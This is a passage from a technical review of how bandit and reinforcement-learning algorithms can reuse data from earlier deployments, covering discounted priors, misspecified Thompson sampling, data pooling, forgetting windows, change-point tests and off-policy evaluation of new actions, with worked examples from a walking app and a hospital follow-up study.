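Without old data, the outer bracket contains only T. The old records therefore act like (κm)^((d+2β)/(d+2β+γ)) extra records from the new population. For d = 2 and α = β = 1, the formula simplifies to T/√(T + (κm)^(4/(4+γ))). With a million old records and 10,000 new decisions, it gives these values:

| Overlap γ | Exploration κ | Old records are worth | Order of regret |
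|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 63,000 | 37 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 95 |
| any | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The formula leaves out constants, so only the ratios between the regrets are meaningful. It also describes the worst case, in which the hard decisions can fall where the old data are thinnest. Cai and colleagues illustrate the last row with an old policy that always chose the third of three actions. Even infinitely many records from that policy would reveal only the third action's rewards, so the learner would still have to compare the other two without help from the old data.

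The algorithm divides users into groups by their features. Within each group it pools old and new rewards and drops any action that is clearly worse than another. If the remaining actions are too close to separate at that level of detail, it splits the group. Old data let it drop actions after fewer trials and split groups more finely. The same limit on regret holds for an algorithm that sees the reward of every action after each decision. So in the worst case, the main obstacle is estimating how responses vary between users, and the need to explore increases regret by at most a constant factor.

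The algorithm needs β, γ and κ in advance, and no algorithm can adapt fully to an unknown β without further assumptions. If at least one reward function is about equally rough at every scale, a second algorithm can estimate β and come within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. In simulations with two features and two or four actions, averaged over 200 runs, the first algorithm consistently had lower regret than a standard method that used no old data. The first algorithm's regret rose with γ.

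These results are consistent with the impossibility result for old data of unknown bias, because Cai and colleagues assume that responses have not changed. Under that assumption, old data can be useless, but they can make the wrong action look best only by chance.

### Differences that nobody measured

That assumption often fails in practice. Gazi and colleagues warn that people in a new deployment may differ substantially from those in earlier ones, even when there is extensive data. They also warn that digital health technology can change the relationship between actions and rewards within a few years.

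In *Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention*, Chen, Shi and Pu (2022) construct a case in which matching people by their features leads to worse decisions. A hospital decides each week whether to contact discharged patients, to prevent readmissions over four weeks. A group of past patients and a group of new patients have the same distribution of features and similar overall readmission rates, around 20%. But most readmissions come in the first two weeks among the past patients and in the last two among the new ones, so the best plan is to contact each group in the two weeks when most of its readmissions occur. Two regression methods that pooled patients with similar features did 81% and 134% worse than Chen and colleagues' proposed method, which compares outcomes instead.

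A prior can allow for unmeasured differences by giving old records less weight than new ones. The power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. In simple models, each old record then counts as a fraction a of a new one. Suppose 40% of 200 earlier users went for a walk after a message, compared with 10% of 50 new users. Full pooling (a = 1) estimates the current rate as (200 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.1)/250 = 0.34. With a = 0.25, the 200 old records count as 50 and the estimate is 0.25.

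The right power depends on the bias b. Choosing a to minimise the expected squared error, as for the single mean in the first section, gives

a = 1/(1 + mb²/σ²).

With 200 old records, a power of a = 0.25 is appropriate for a bias of 0.12σ, or about 6 percentage points in this example. The observed difference is 30 points, so a = 0.25 relies on the old data far too much. The formula also implies that m old records are worth at most σ²/b² new ones, however large m is, which is about 67 for a bias of 0.12σ. If a team kept a = 0.25 after collecting 20,000 old records, it would count them as 5,000 new records, although they are worth only 66.

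A robust mixture prior uses the new data to set the discount on the old data. It combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one, and Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards whichever gave the new data the higher probability. Suppose the team puts 80% of the weight on the old data's prior and 20% on a flat prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The observed result, 5 walks among 50 new users, has a probability of about 0.02 under the flat prior and about 0.000013 under the old data's prior. The weight on the old data's prior therefore falls from 80% to 0.3%, and the estimated rate is 0.12. If 18 of the 50 had gone for a walk, that weight would have risen to about 95% and the estimate would be 0.39.

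The mixture corrects only conflicts that can be detected in the new data. Fifty users are enough to detect a difference of 30 points, but too few to detect a difference of 5. In a bandit, a pessimistic prior can also prevent the algorithm from collecting the data that would reveal the conflict. This matters for the health trials that have started their algorithms from priors based on earlier studies.

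### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

At each decision, Thompson sampling draws one set of mean rewards at random from its posterior, which is the prior updated with the data so far, and picks the action with the highest mean reward in that draw. An action with an uncertain mean sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps testing it. An overconfident prior can make the algorithm stop testing an action too early.

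Liu and Li (2016) analysed a problem with two actions and a prior over a finite number of possible environments. If the prior gives the true environment a small probability p, worst-case regret is of order √(T/p), so reducing p from 0.5 to 0.005 multiplies it by about 10. In *Meta Dynamic Pricing*, Bastani, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) cite findings that Thompson sampling with normally distributed rewards can fail to settle on the best action if its prior is too narrow. They also cite findings that a wrong prior can make regret grow exponentially with d in linear problems with d features.

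Such results hold for the least favourable environment. A team with many users may care more about average performance across them. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, assume that each user's mean rewards come from a population distribution P, while the algorithm starts from a different prior P′. They measure the error by the total variation distance ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to any event. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, then over T decisions the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

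2T²ε.

The proof has three steps.

1. At each decision, the error in the prior changes the probabilities of the actions by at most 2ε on average.
2. Over T decisions, the chance that the algorithm behaves differently from one with the right prior is therefore at most 2Tε.
3. When the two do behave differently, the difference in total reward is at most T.

Suppose 1% of new users belong to a type absent from the old population and the prior is otherwise right. Then ε is at most 0.01. With 10 decisions per user, the expected loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With 100 decisions, the bound is 200, more than the total available reward of 100, so it is uninformative. With T decisions per user, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2T).

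Simchowitz and colleagues construct a pair of priors for which the loss is about T²ε/2, so the factor T² is unavoidable in general. Their example has far more actions than decisions, so an app with four messages may lose much less. They also extend the upper bound to algorithms that draw k samples from the posterior at each decision and pick the action with the highest value in any of them, which makes the bound k times as large.

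For normal distributions in which every action has the same standard deviation s across users, ε is at most the distance between the two sets of means divided by s. The same error in the means can therefore do more harm when users are more alike, because s is smaller. For example, an error of 0.05 in one action's mean gives an ε of at most 0.05 if s is 1, and at most 0.5 if s is 0.1.

The number of past users needed to estimate a prior grows as 1/ε². If a team doubles the number of decisions per user, keeping the same bound on the total loss requires an ε a quarter as large, and therefore 16 times as many past users. The prior also has to include the right features of the population. In one simulation with six actions and 10 decisions per user, some actions had correlated rewards, so the result of one gave information about the others. An algorithm that learned both the means and the correlations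 from 5,000 users performed nearly as well afterwards as one that started with the correct prior. An algorithm that learned only the means levelled off at a much lower reward.

### Learning a prior across products

Bastani and colleagues estimate the prior while the system is in use. In their model, a shop sells N products one after another, each for T periods, and sets a price in every period. Demand depends on the price and on d observed features. The coefficients differ from product to product but all come from one normal distribution, which the shop does not know. From records of earlier products, the shop can learn what demand curves are typical and how much they vary, though not the demand curve of a new product.

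The simpler algorithm, Meta-DP, is given the covariance of the coefficients but not their mean. It prices the first few products using Thompson sampling with a very wide prior. For each later product, it centres the prior on the average of its coefficient estimates for all earlier products. Meta-DP++ also estimates the covariance. After i products, it enlarges this estimate by an amount proportional to 1/√i, because an estimate from few products may be too small, which would make the prior too narrow.

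The theorems bound how much less revenue each algorithm earns than Thompson sampling with the true prior. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this shortfall is at most d²N√T for an algorithm that starts every product with a wide prior, where N is the number of products. Meta-DP reduces the bound to d²√(NT) + d³√T, so its average shortfall per product tends to zero as N grows. The proof relies on the randomness of early sales. A small error in the prior mean affects the algorithm's later beliefs in the same way as slightly different noise in the first few observations, so the distribution of those beliefs is close to what it would be with the correct mean.

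The guarantee for Meta-DP++ is much weaker. It establishes an improvement over the wide prior only after about d⁴T² products, or about 56 million when d = 5 and T = 300. In simulations with those values, Meta-DP++ was already clearly ahead with hundreds of products, so the theorem is a poor guide to when the method starts to help. A version without the widening did much worse on the products just after the initial exploration.

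A separate simulation tested Meta-DP with 700 products and 20 runs. Always starting with the wide prior caused 39% more regret than Meta-DP and 48% more than the true prior, so Meta-DP's regret was about 6% higher than with the true prior.

Bastani and colleagues also tested Meta-DP++ on 208,085 applications to an American online car lender from 2002 to 2004. They treated each combination of state, loan length and type of car purchase as a product, 589 in all, and averaged results over 100 random orderings. Meta-DP++ again had lower regret than a method with a wide prior, the version without widening, and a single regression with the product categories as features. The true demand coefficients need not have been normally distributed here, so the method tolerated some error in its model.

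Because the orderings are random, this tests learning across products, not across time. Random ordering guarantees that later products resemble earlier ones on average, as the method requires. Four deployments of a walking app are too few to estimate a distribution of deployments, but the app could treat each user as a separate problem and learn from hundreds of them. This would require assuming that new users come from the same distribution as earlier ones. A relaunch for people with high blood pressure may violate that assumption. The widening would then not be enough, because it allows only for sampling error.

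### Choosing weights for decisions

Chen and colleagues do not need a common distribution. They use a bias bound V on the difference in mean reward and on the sum of the absolute differences in transition probabilities, for every combination of week, state and action. Their algorithm estimates each quantity as λ times the average from n new records plus 1 − λ times the average from m old ones. It chooses λ to minimise the margin of error

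√((L/2) · (λ²/n + (1 − λ)²/m)) + (1 − λ)V,

where L is again a slowly growing logarithm. The square root allows for noise and the other term for the largest possible bias. The algorithm explores in proportion to such margins, so smaller ones mean less exploration. Once n reaches L/(2V²), the best λ is 1 and the old data drop out.

The table shows the weight on the new data for L = 10, V = 0.1 and m = 1,000. The last column gives the weight that would minimise expected squared error if the bias were exactly 0.1 and rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5.

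| New records | Chen and colleagues' rule | Full pooling | Least squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

At first, the rule relies on old data far more heavily than an estimate designed for accuracy would, and then it drops the old data completely. This is because the margin has to cover unusually large random errors, so noise matters more relative to bias than it does in an average squared error.

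Chen and colleagues prove that pooling gives a strictly smaller upper bound on regret than using new data alone if V is at most √(L/2) and the old data contain at least one record for every combination of week, state and action. With L = 10, the limit on V is about 2.2. Every possible environment is within this limit, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute differences in probabilities sum to at most 2. The improvement can therefore be tiny. With V = 1, for example, the old data have weight only while there are fewer than five new records. The later journal version, *Data-Pooling Reinforcement Learning for Preventative Healthcare Intervention*, quantifies the reduction in the bound.

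The theorem requires a known V. In practice, Chen and colleagues multiply the observed difference between the old and new estimates by a constant near 1, which they tune by cross-validation. The guarantee does not cover this version.

The researchers tested it on follow-up contact after discharge from a large Asian teaching hospital. The old data were 9,766 records from July to October 2010. They used data on patients discharged from November 2010 to February 2011 to build a simulator with 146 patient types. Hospital staff had chosen riskier patients for follow-up, which made follow-up look less effective than it was, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. They then ran each algorithm on simulated patients for 50 weeks and repeated this 100 times.

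| Method | Total regret | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pooling | 2,813 | 9.80% |
| Regression on patient features | 3,529 | 8.93% |
| Clustering | 3,848 | 10.29% |
| Full pooling | 4,095 | 9.98% |
| New data only | 4,405 | 10.58% |

Adaptive pooling reduced regret by 36% compared with new data alone. Total cost, which includes readmissions that no policy could prevent, fell by 3%. The regression had the lowest readmission rate but a higher total cost, because regret includes the cost of follow-up as well as readmissions.

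Full pooling did badly because the old data as a whole favoured no follow-up for anyone, which was the wrong policy for more than half of the simulated patients. There were so many old records that the new ones hardly changed this policy. The clustering method either merged a group of past patients with the new ones or excluded it. In one run, random variation led it to wrongly exclude a similar group for the last 20 weeks, while adaptive pooling changed that group's weight gradually.

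The old and new data came from the same hospital, only a few months apart, so the experiment is better evidence about sharing data between different types of patient than about using data that have aged. It also shows that a team can pool data without individual records from the old data set. The method needs only counts and averages, which a hospital could take from another institution or a published study.

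### What data can check

As soon as people sign up, and before any rewards arrive, a team can compare the mix of their measured features with that of earlier users, calculate the weights and find the effective sample size. If the old logs include the probability of each action, the team can also see which actions the old policy rarely took, and for which users.

The team needs new rewards to check whether people with the same features still respond as before, and it often needs more old records than it has. If 200 earlier users had a response rate of 40%, the standard error of that rate is 3.5 percentage points. Even with unlimited new users, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect a true change of 5 points only about 30% of the time. The test is weaker still for particular age groups or for messages that the algorithm seldom sends. The team can send each message to a small random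 share of new users, so that the algorithm keeps testing even the messages its prior rates lowest.

No amount of old data can show how a type of person absent from the data would have responded. A team also cannot confirm from past records that its next users will come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

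## Theory: how much history to keep over many deployments

After several deployments, a team has multiple old datasets and must decide how much of this history to use. Adding older datasets reduces the noise in the team's estimates, but the older a dataset is, the more likely it is to be outdated. The simplest policy is to use a window of data from the latest few deployments.

### The best window for a drifting mean

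Suppose a message's mean reward moves by δ from each deployment to the next, always in the same direction. Each deployment provides H observations with standard deviation σ. At the end of a deployment, the team averages the observations from the latest w deployments, including the current one. The average has a standard error of σ/√(wH). The data are (w − 1)/2 deployments old on average, so the drift adds a bias of δ(w − 1)/2. The sum of the two errors,

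σ/√(wH) + δ(w − 1)/2,

is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero. This requires σ/(√H · w^(3/2)) = δ, so the best window is

w = (σ/(δ√H))^(2/3).

With σ = 1, H = 100 and δ = 0.01, w is 10^(2/3), or between 4 and 5 deployments.

| Deployments in window | Standard error | Bias from drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
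| 10 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.117 |

A window of half or twice the best length still beats using only the current deployment's data, but a window of 20 is worse. If the mean drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. If each deployment has eight times as many observations, the best window is half as long, because the team needs old data less.

How much history to keep depends on the direction of the changes as well as their size. If the mean is equally likely to move up or down each time, the changes partly cancel, and the expected squared error is about σ²/(wH) + δ²w/3. This error is smallest at w = √3 · σ/(δ√H), which is about 17 deployments in the example. With steady drift, the squared error is smallest at about 6 deployments.

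### Choosing the window from the data

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the same trade-off for learning a classifier from a stream of observations. The best window depends on the rate of drift, which is usually unknown, but the paper's algorithm chooses a window without estimating that rate.

The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest observation. At each step, it compares the estimate from its current window of r observations with the estimate from the latest 2r. If they differ by no more than four times the margin of error, it doubles the window. Otherwise, it stops at r. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best error bound for any window. If nothing has changed, the algorithm very probably keeps doubling until its window contains more than half of the data, and its error bound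 is then of nearly the same order as if it used all the data.

The proof multiplies the statistical error by a large constant, 21, so the guarantee allows the algorithm to do worse than using the newest data alone. This is consistent with Oberst and colleagues' point that no method can beat new data alone at every possible bias. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses a similar growing window to estimate a set of probabilities, such as those of each next state in an MDP.

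In a bandit, forgetting also has to make the algorithm try neglected actions again, because it gets no new data about them otherwise.

### Windows, discounts and restarts in a bandit

Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, compare three ways for a UCB algorithm to forget.

- A sliding window calculates each action's average reward and number of uses from the latest τ decisions only.
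- Discounting gives a result from k decisions ago a weight of γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. The weights add up to at most about 1/(1 − γ), which plays the role of the window length.
- A restart erases all results every τ decisions.

Forgetting reduces an action's effective number of observations, which widens its margin of error until the algorithm tries that action again. With a sliding window, the system must store every result in the window. Discounting needs only a running average and a total weight for each action, but very old results never disappear completely, and the bound on regret has an extra factor of log T. Restarts are simple but inefficient, because regret accumulates quickly just after the algorithm loses all its data. A team that launches every version without old data in effect restarts at each deployment.

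### Variation budgets

To set τ, a team needs some measure of how much the environment changes. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) uses a variation budget V_T, which is an upper limit on the total change over T decisions. The change at each step is the largest change in any action's mean reward. The total can come from gradual drift or a few sudden jumps. The paper measures dynamic regret, which is regret against the best action at each moment.

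With K actions, every policy has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least order (KV_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The proof constructs a difficult environment.

1. Divide the T decisions into batches of length τ. In each batch, one action is better than the others by g. Choose this action afresh at random for each batch, so that earlier batches give no information about it.
2. Set g to about √(K/τ), which is too small for any algorithm to identify the better action reliably within a batch. The algorithm then loses about gτ = √(Kτ) per batch.
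3. Over T/τ batches, the loss is about T√(K/τ). Shorter batches increase it but also use up more of the budget, because the total variation is about gT/τ. The shortest batches that the budget allows have a length of about K^(1/3) · (T/V_T)^(2/3), which gives the stated regret.

Wei and Srivastava prove that a sliding window or restart interval of this length achieves the lowest possible order of regret. For K = 4, T = 10,000 and V_T = 0.5, the length is about 1,170 decisions and the regret is of order 585. In an unchanging environment, the regret would be of order √(KT) = 200.

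The formula agrees with the calculation for a single mean. If the budget allows a change of δ per deployment of H decisions, the best window is of order (√K/(δ√H))^(2/3) deployments. The factor √K replaces σ because the algorithm has to divide its observations among K actions. With K = 4, H = 100 and δ = 0.01, the window is about 7 deployments.

Besbes and colleagues tested a restarting algorithm on two actions whose mean rewards rose and fell in waves. They ran 20,000 repetitions, with the number of decisions, T, ranging from 3,000 to 40,000. With a fixed budget, regret grew as about T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew in proportion to √T, regret over this range grew as T^0.92, faster than the predicted T^0.83.

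### Unknown amounts of change

An environment may also stay the same for long periods and then change abruptly. If it goes through J stable periods in T decisions, the lowest possible order of regret is √(JT), ignoring factors such as the number of actions. Wei and Srivastava note that windows and discounts can come close to this in a simple bandit if J is known. According to *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021), fixed windows, discounts and restart intervals had achieved J^(1/3) · T^(2/3) at best in MDPs and other more complex problems. With five stable periods in a million decisions, the two expressions are about 2,200 and 17,000. A method that forgets on a fixed schedule keeps discarding good data while nothing is changing.

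Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, needs to know neither J nor the variation budget. It runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, such as UCB. One copy covers a whole block of decisions, and MASTER starts shorter copies without any data at random times within the block. The shortest copy in progress makes the decisions while the others pause. MASTER then applies two tests:

- If average reward falls too far below the algorithm's upper confidence limits, the environment has probably become worse.
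- If a short copy earns clearly more than the lowest upper limit so far in the block, some action has probably improved. The long-running copy might have missed this because it had stopped trying that action.

If either test detects a change, MASTER erases everything and restarts. Otherwise it begins a new block twice as long as the last. In bandits and in MDPs with episodes of fixed length, its regret has the lowest possible order, up to logarithmic factors, whether changes are few or gradual.

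The short copies provide the evidence that the policy in Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result failed to collect. They also add regret, and MASTER's guarantee is never better than order √T, so it does not deliver the savings that Cheung and Lyu proved impossible without a bias bound. MASTER also erases all its data after a change, including the part that is still valid.

In practice, MASTER may need far more data than any team has. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) shows that MASTER's tests are ineffective over a wide range of deployment lengths, up to at least 1.24 billion decisions. Within this range, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. An app that makes five decisions a day for each of 1,000 users would need about 680 years to make that many decisions. In the paper's experiments, methods built on statistical change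 detection did better, although they lack MASTER's guarantee.

### Finding the latest stable period

Between deployments, a team can search its records for the last change and use only the data since then. Li, Shi and colleagues do this in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* by testing whether the optimal Q-function stays constant over time. This function gives the long-run value of each action in each state under the best policy. If it is constant, so is the best policy. The test also avoids estimating the full transition dynamics, which is difficult when the state has many features.

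1. Take a short period at the end of the records and consider each possible change time within it, apart from those near the ends.
2. For each of these times, estimate the Q-function separately from the records before and after it. Measure the difference between the two estimates, giving less weight to change times that leave few records on one side.
3. Find the largest weighted difference, and use simulated noise to calculate how often one this large would occur if nothing had changed.
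4. If the result is not statistically significant, extend the period further into the past and repeat. Stop at the first significant result and keep the longest period that passed.

In simulations with 25 or 100 people and a change halfway through 100 time steps, the test kept false alarms close to the chosen rate. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones. Li and colleagues then simulated repeated updates for 200 people, with a new change about every 50 steps. When actions had strong effects, policies learned from the latest stable period produced much higher rewards than policies learned from all the data. They usually did at least as well as policies learned by giving recent records more weight.

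The researchers also used data from the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent activity suggestions to medical interns in randomly chosen weeks. They learned policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how many steps a day each policy would produce. For interns in emergency medicine, the method used only the latest six of the 22 weeks, and its policies produced an estimated 130 to 170 more steps a day than policies learned from all 22. For those in paediatrics, it used the latest five weeks, and its policies produced about 40 to 110 fewer steps. Conditions in paediatrics probably changed twice and ended up similar to how they began, so the method had discarded old data that were relevant again. The estimates assume that nothing changed in the last four weeks.

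A test can also lead to keeping old data that should be dropped. In the earlier example with 25 new and 400 old observations, if the bias is two standard errors, full pooling has almost four times the expected squared error of using the new data alone. A conventional test at the 5% level fails to detect a bias of this size about half the time.

### A separate history for each part of the model

A single cut-off date treats all the data from a period alike. If one message stopped working last month, the team loses its older data on every other message too. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso instead choose a separate history for each reward entry and each transition row. A reward entry is the mean reward for one action in one state, and a transition row is the set of probabilities of each next state after that action. (For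 neural networks, replay buffers with local forgetting apply a similar idea to stored records.)

In this model, the MDP changes only between deployments, each of which provides H observations. At each boundary, at most a fraction ε of the reward entries and at most a fraction ε of the individual transition probabilities change. The algorithm is given the times of the boundaries, but not what has changed.

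For each past deployment, it stores a summary with three items per state and action: the number of observations, the sum of the rewards and the number of times each next state followed. With 50 states and 4 actions, a summary contains 10,400 numbers. The algorithm keeps the latest B summaries and repeats these steps before every observation:

1. For each state and action, pool the current deployment's data with those of the last m deployments, for every m from 0 to B. Calculate the average reward r̄ and the observed frequencies p̄ of the next states.
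2. Construct a confidence set around each. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the pool has N observations, the interval for the mean reward is r̄ ± √(2L/N), where L is a slowly growing logarithm. The set for the transition row contains all probability distributions whose absolute differences from p̄ add up to at most √(2Λ/N), where Λ = L + S·log 2 and S is the number of states. If N is 0, the set allows every possible value.
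3. Starting with m = 0, add one earlier deployment at a time for as long as all the sets so far have at least one value in common. Do this separately for the reward entry and the transition row.
4. Estimate the mean reward as the midpoint of the values that the reward intervals share. For the transition row, choose the shared distribution closest to equal probabilities.
5. Calculate the best policy for the estimated MDP. Then receive the next observation and update the counts.

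At the end of the deployment, the algorithm stores a new summary and deletes the oldest if it has more than B.

The table shows how this works for one reward entry with L = 10.

| Data in the pool | Observations | Average | Interval | Shared by all intervals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current deployment | 200 | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.92 | 0.28 to 0.92 |
| Plus the last one | 800 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
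| Plus the one before | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | none |

The algorithm uses the current deployment and the one before it, and estimates the mean reward as 0.50.

This procedure limits the harm from changes that are too small to detect. Suppose an entry has been constant for the last three deployments, but the algorithm goes back five because the intervals still overlap. Its estimate must lie inside the interval for the last three. That interval very probably contains the true value too, in which case the error is at most the interval's width. Pooling all the data after a test finds no change does not limit the error in this way.

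### Why about 1/ε summaries are enough

If a fraction ε of the reward entries changes at each boundary, an entry stays the same for about 1/ε deployments on average. The amount of data collected in that time is proportional to H/ε, so the typical error is of order √(ε/H). With a memory of B deployments, the error is at best of order 1/√(BH). These two errors are of the same order when B = 1/ε, so a longer memory would not improve the rate. The algorithm therefore needs about 50 summaries for ε = 0.02 and 200 for ε = 0.005.

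Maity and colleagues measure a policy's loss as the gap between its expected discounted reward and that of the best policy. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Leaving out a constant, the long-run average loss is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(κ/(vH)) · [√(εL) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · √(ηΛ)].

Here v is the lowest probability that an observation concerns any particular state-action pair. The largest share of its discounted time that a policy can spend on one pair is κ divided by the number of pairs. The fraction of transition rows that may change is η, the smaller of 1 and Sε/2. It can be much larger than ε because changing just two probabilities alters a whole row. If Sε is at most 2 and the other quantities stay fixed, the loss is of order √(ε/H), up to logarithms. Starting afresh each time would give a loss of order 1/√H.

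The formula predicts the rate better than it predicts the size of the loss. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.8, ε = 0.02 and 1,000 observations per deployment, it gives a loss of at least 100, although the loss cannot exceed 10. The formula also applies to a long series of deployments. After D deployments, the bound includes an extra 1/D term, alongside κε and κη, to account for initial learning. With only four deployments, as in HeartSteps, this term is 0.25 and can easily exceed κε.

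### The simulation

Maity and colleagues simulated an MDP with 50 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.8, and averaged the results over 50 runs. At each boundary between deployments, either four reward entries and four transition rows changed (ε = 0.02) or one of each did (ε = 0.005). They compared their algorithm with restarting in every deployment, pooling the full history, and using one shared window for the whole model. The shared window was the shortest history the algorithm selected for any entry or row.

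Keeping separate histories gave the lowest average loss by the end. Over the final 40 deployments, the loss was 28.2% lower than with the shared window at ε = 0.02 and 65.2% lower at ε = 0.005. Full pooling became worse as deployments accumulated. Reusing old data reduced the loss early in each deployment compared with restarting.

The design of the simulation favoured separate histories. All changes occurred within a fixed fifth of the reward entries and a fixed fifth of the transition rows, so old data on the rest stayed valid throughout. At ε = 0.005, a changeable reward entry lasted 40 deployments on average, but something in the model changed at every boundary, and a single detected change shortened the shared window for all entries and rows. New mean rewards also ranged from −0.65 to 0.65, compared with −0.10 to 0.10 at the start, which made many changes easy to detect. Only 2% of transition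 rows changed at ε = 0.02, while the theorem's worst case allows up to half.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Known boundaries suit redeployed systems because the team knows when it launched each version. But the environment can also change during a deployment, as when users gradually tire of prompts. A single summary of that deployment would then mix data from before and after the change. The team could keep weekly summaries instead, but these would take more storage and computation.

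The algorithm uses the change budget ε only to set the memory B and the confidence level, and the bound for a general B grows only logarithmically if B is too large. A team that does not know ε can therefore keep more summaries than it expects to need.

The theorems also assume that the changes do not depend on random variation in the data. A redesign may violate this assumption because the team chooses which messages to rewrite after seeing their results. If some of the rewritten messages did badly partly by chance, the changes depend on the same noise that affects the estimates.

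The most demanding assumption is that each observation's state and action are drawn at random, independently of the other observations, and that every combination has a positive probability. Under this assumption, the algorithm's policy does not affect which data it receives, so the problem behind the impossibility result never arises. In a real deployment, the policy would rarely choose an action that looked bad in the old data. If it chose that action only ten times in some state, the current interval with L = 10 would be r̄ ± 1.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Almost any old average would be compatible with that interval, so the algorithm would keep the outdated data and continue to avoid the action. The team can prevent this by assigning some actions at random, but it cannot assign users to states at random.

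## New actions: what old data can and cannot say about them

Keeping a separate history for each action does not help with a new message, because its history is empty. Suppose that in the old records message A gets 30% of users to walk and message B gets 20%. Those records would be the same whether a new message C gets 5% or 50% of users to walk. Collecting more records of A and B would not help, even if nothing else has changed. The team can predict C's effect only by assuming that C resembles A or B in some respect, and it cannot confirm that assumption from the old records.

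### Estimates that leave out new actions

Before a relaunch, a team may want to estimate from old logs how well a new policy would do. This is off-policy evaluation. Its standard method, inverse propensity scoring (IPS), applies importance weights to actions instead of users. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the old policy chose action a for a user with features x, and π(a|x) the probability that the new policy would. The estimate from n old records is

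(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · rᵢ.

If the new policy sends message A twice as often as the old one did, each old result of A counts twice. Message C has no old results, so it adds nothing to the sum, and the estimate in effect gives it a reward of zero.

Whether zero is a cautious guess depends on the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, zero is the worst value and a learning algorithm avoids C. If they run from −1 to 0, zero is the best value and the algorithm favours actions that nobody has tried. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives an example on the second scale, with a good policy whose true mean reward is −0.1 and a bad one whose mean is −0.7. Suppose the bad policy picks untried actions 60% of the time and each of them yields −1. The estimate leaves out the −0.6 that these actions contribute to its mean, so both policies appear to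 earn −0.1. Even unlimited data would not correct this bias.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Forbid every untried action.
- Fill in a reward for untried actions, either the lowest possible one or a prediction from a regression model.
- Limit the total probability that the new policy may give to untried actions.

Without listing the untried actions, a team can estimate how often the new policy picks them. The average of the weights π/π₀ over the old records estimates the probability that the new policy picks an action the old policy could have taken. If the weights average 0.7, the new policy picks untried actions about 30% of the time.

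In tests on image classification and credit-card data, forbidding untried actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Limiting the probability of untried actions did well on both datasets. Doubly robust estimation, which uses inverse propensity scoring to correct a regression model's predictions, also did well on both, but its performance fell when the regression model had fewer features.

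These tests were easier than the case of message C. The researchers removed an action only for images where the old policy's probability of choosing it fell below 0.01, so the action was usually still available for other images, and a regression model could learn from those. A newly written message has no results for anyone. Limiting the probability of sending it caps the possible harm but gives no reason to prefer one new message to another. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) still lists new actions, and logs from an old policy that never varied its choice, as cases that existing methods cannot evaluate.

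### Describing actions by features

A team usually knows something about a new message, such as its length, tone and topic. An action embedding is a list of such features, or a vector of numbers that serves the same purpose. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) replace the weight on each action with a weight on its embedding. This new weight is the probability of that embedding under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

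To apply their worked example to the app, suppose each message is a template whose wording varies at random, so the text comes out as encouragement, a tip or a joke. The old policy sent template 2 in 20% of cases and template 3 in 80%. The new policy would send template 1, which is new, in 20% of cases and template 2 in 80%. IPS has no weight for template 1. But all three templates produce all three kinds of text:

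| Kind of text | Share under old policy | Share under new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Tip | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Joke | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The weighted average of the old rewards is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward under two assumptions. The old policy must have had some chance of sending every kind of text that the new policy would send. The template must also affect the reward only through the kind of text, so that a joke from template 1 works as well as a joke from template 3.

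The team cannot fully test the second assumption. It can use the old records to compare jokes from templates 2 and 3 with each other, but not with jokes from template 1. Adding features to the description of a message makes the assumption more plausible but the required overlap less likely. If the description includes the exact wording, it leaves out nothing about the message, but no old message matches it.

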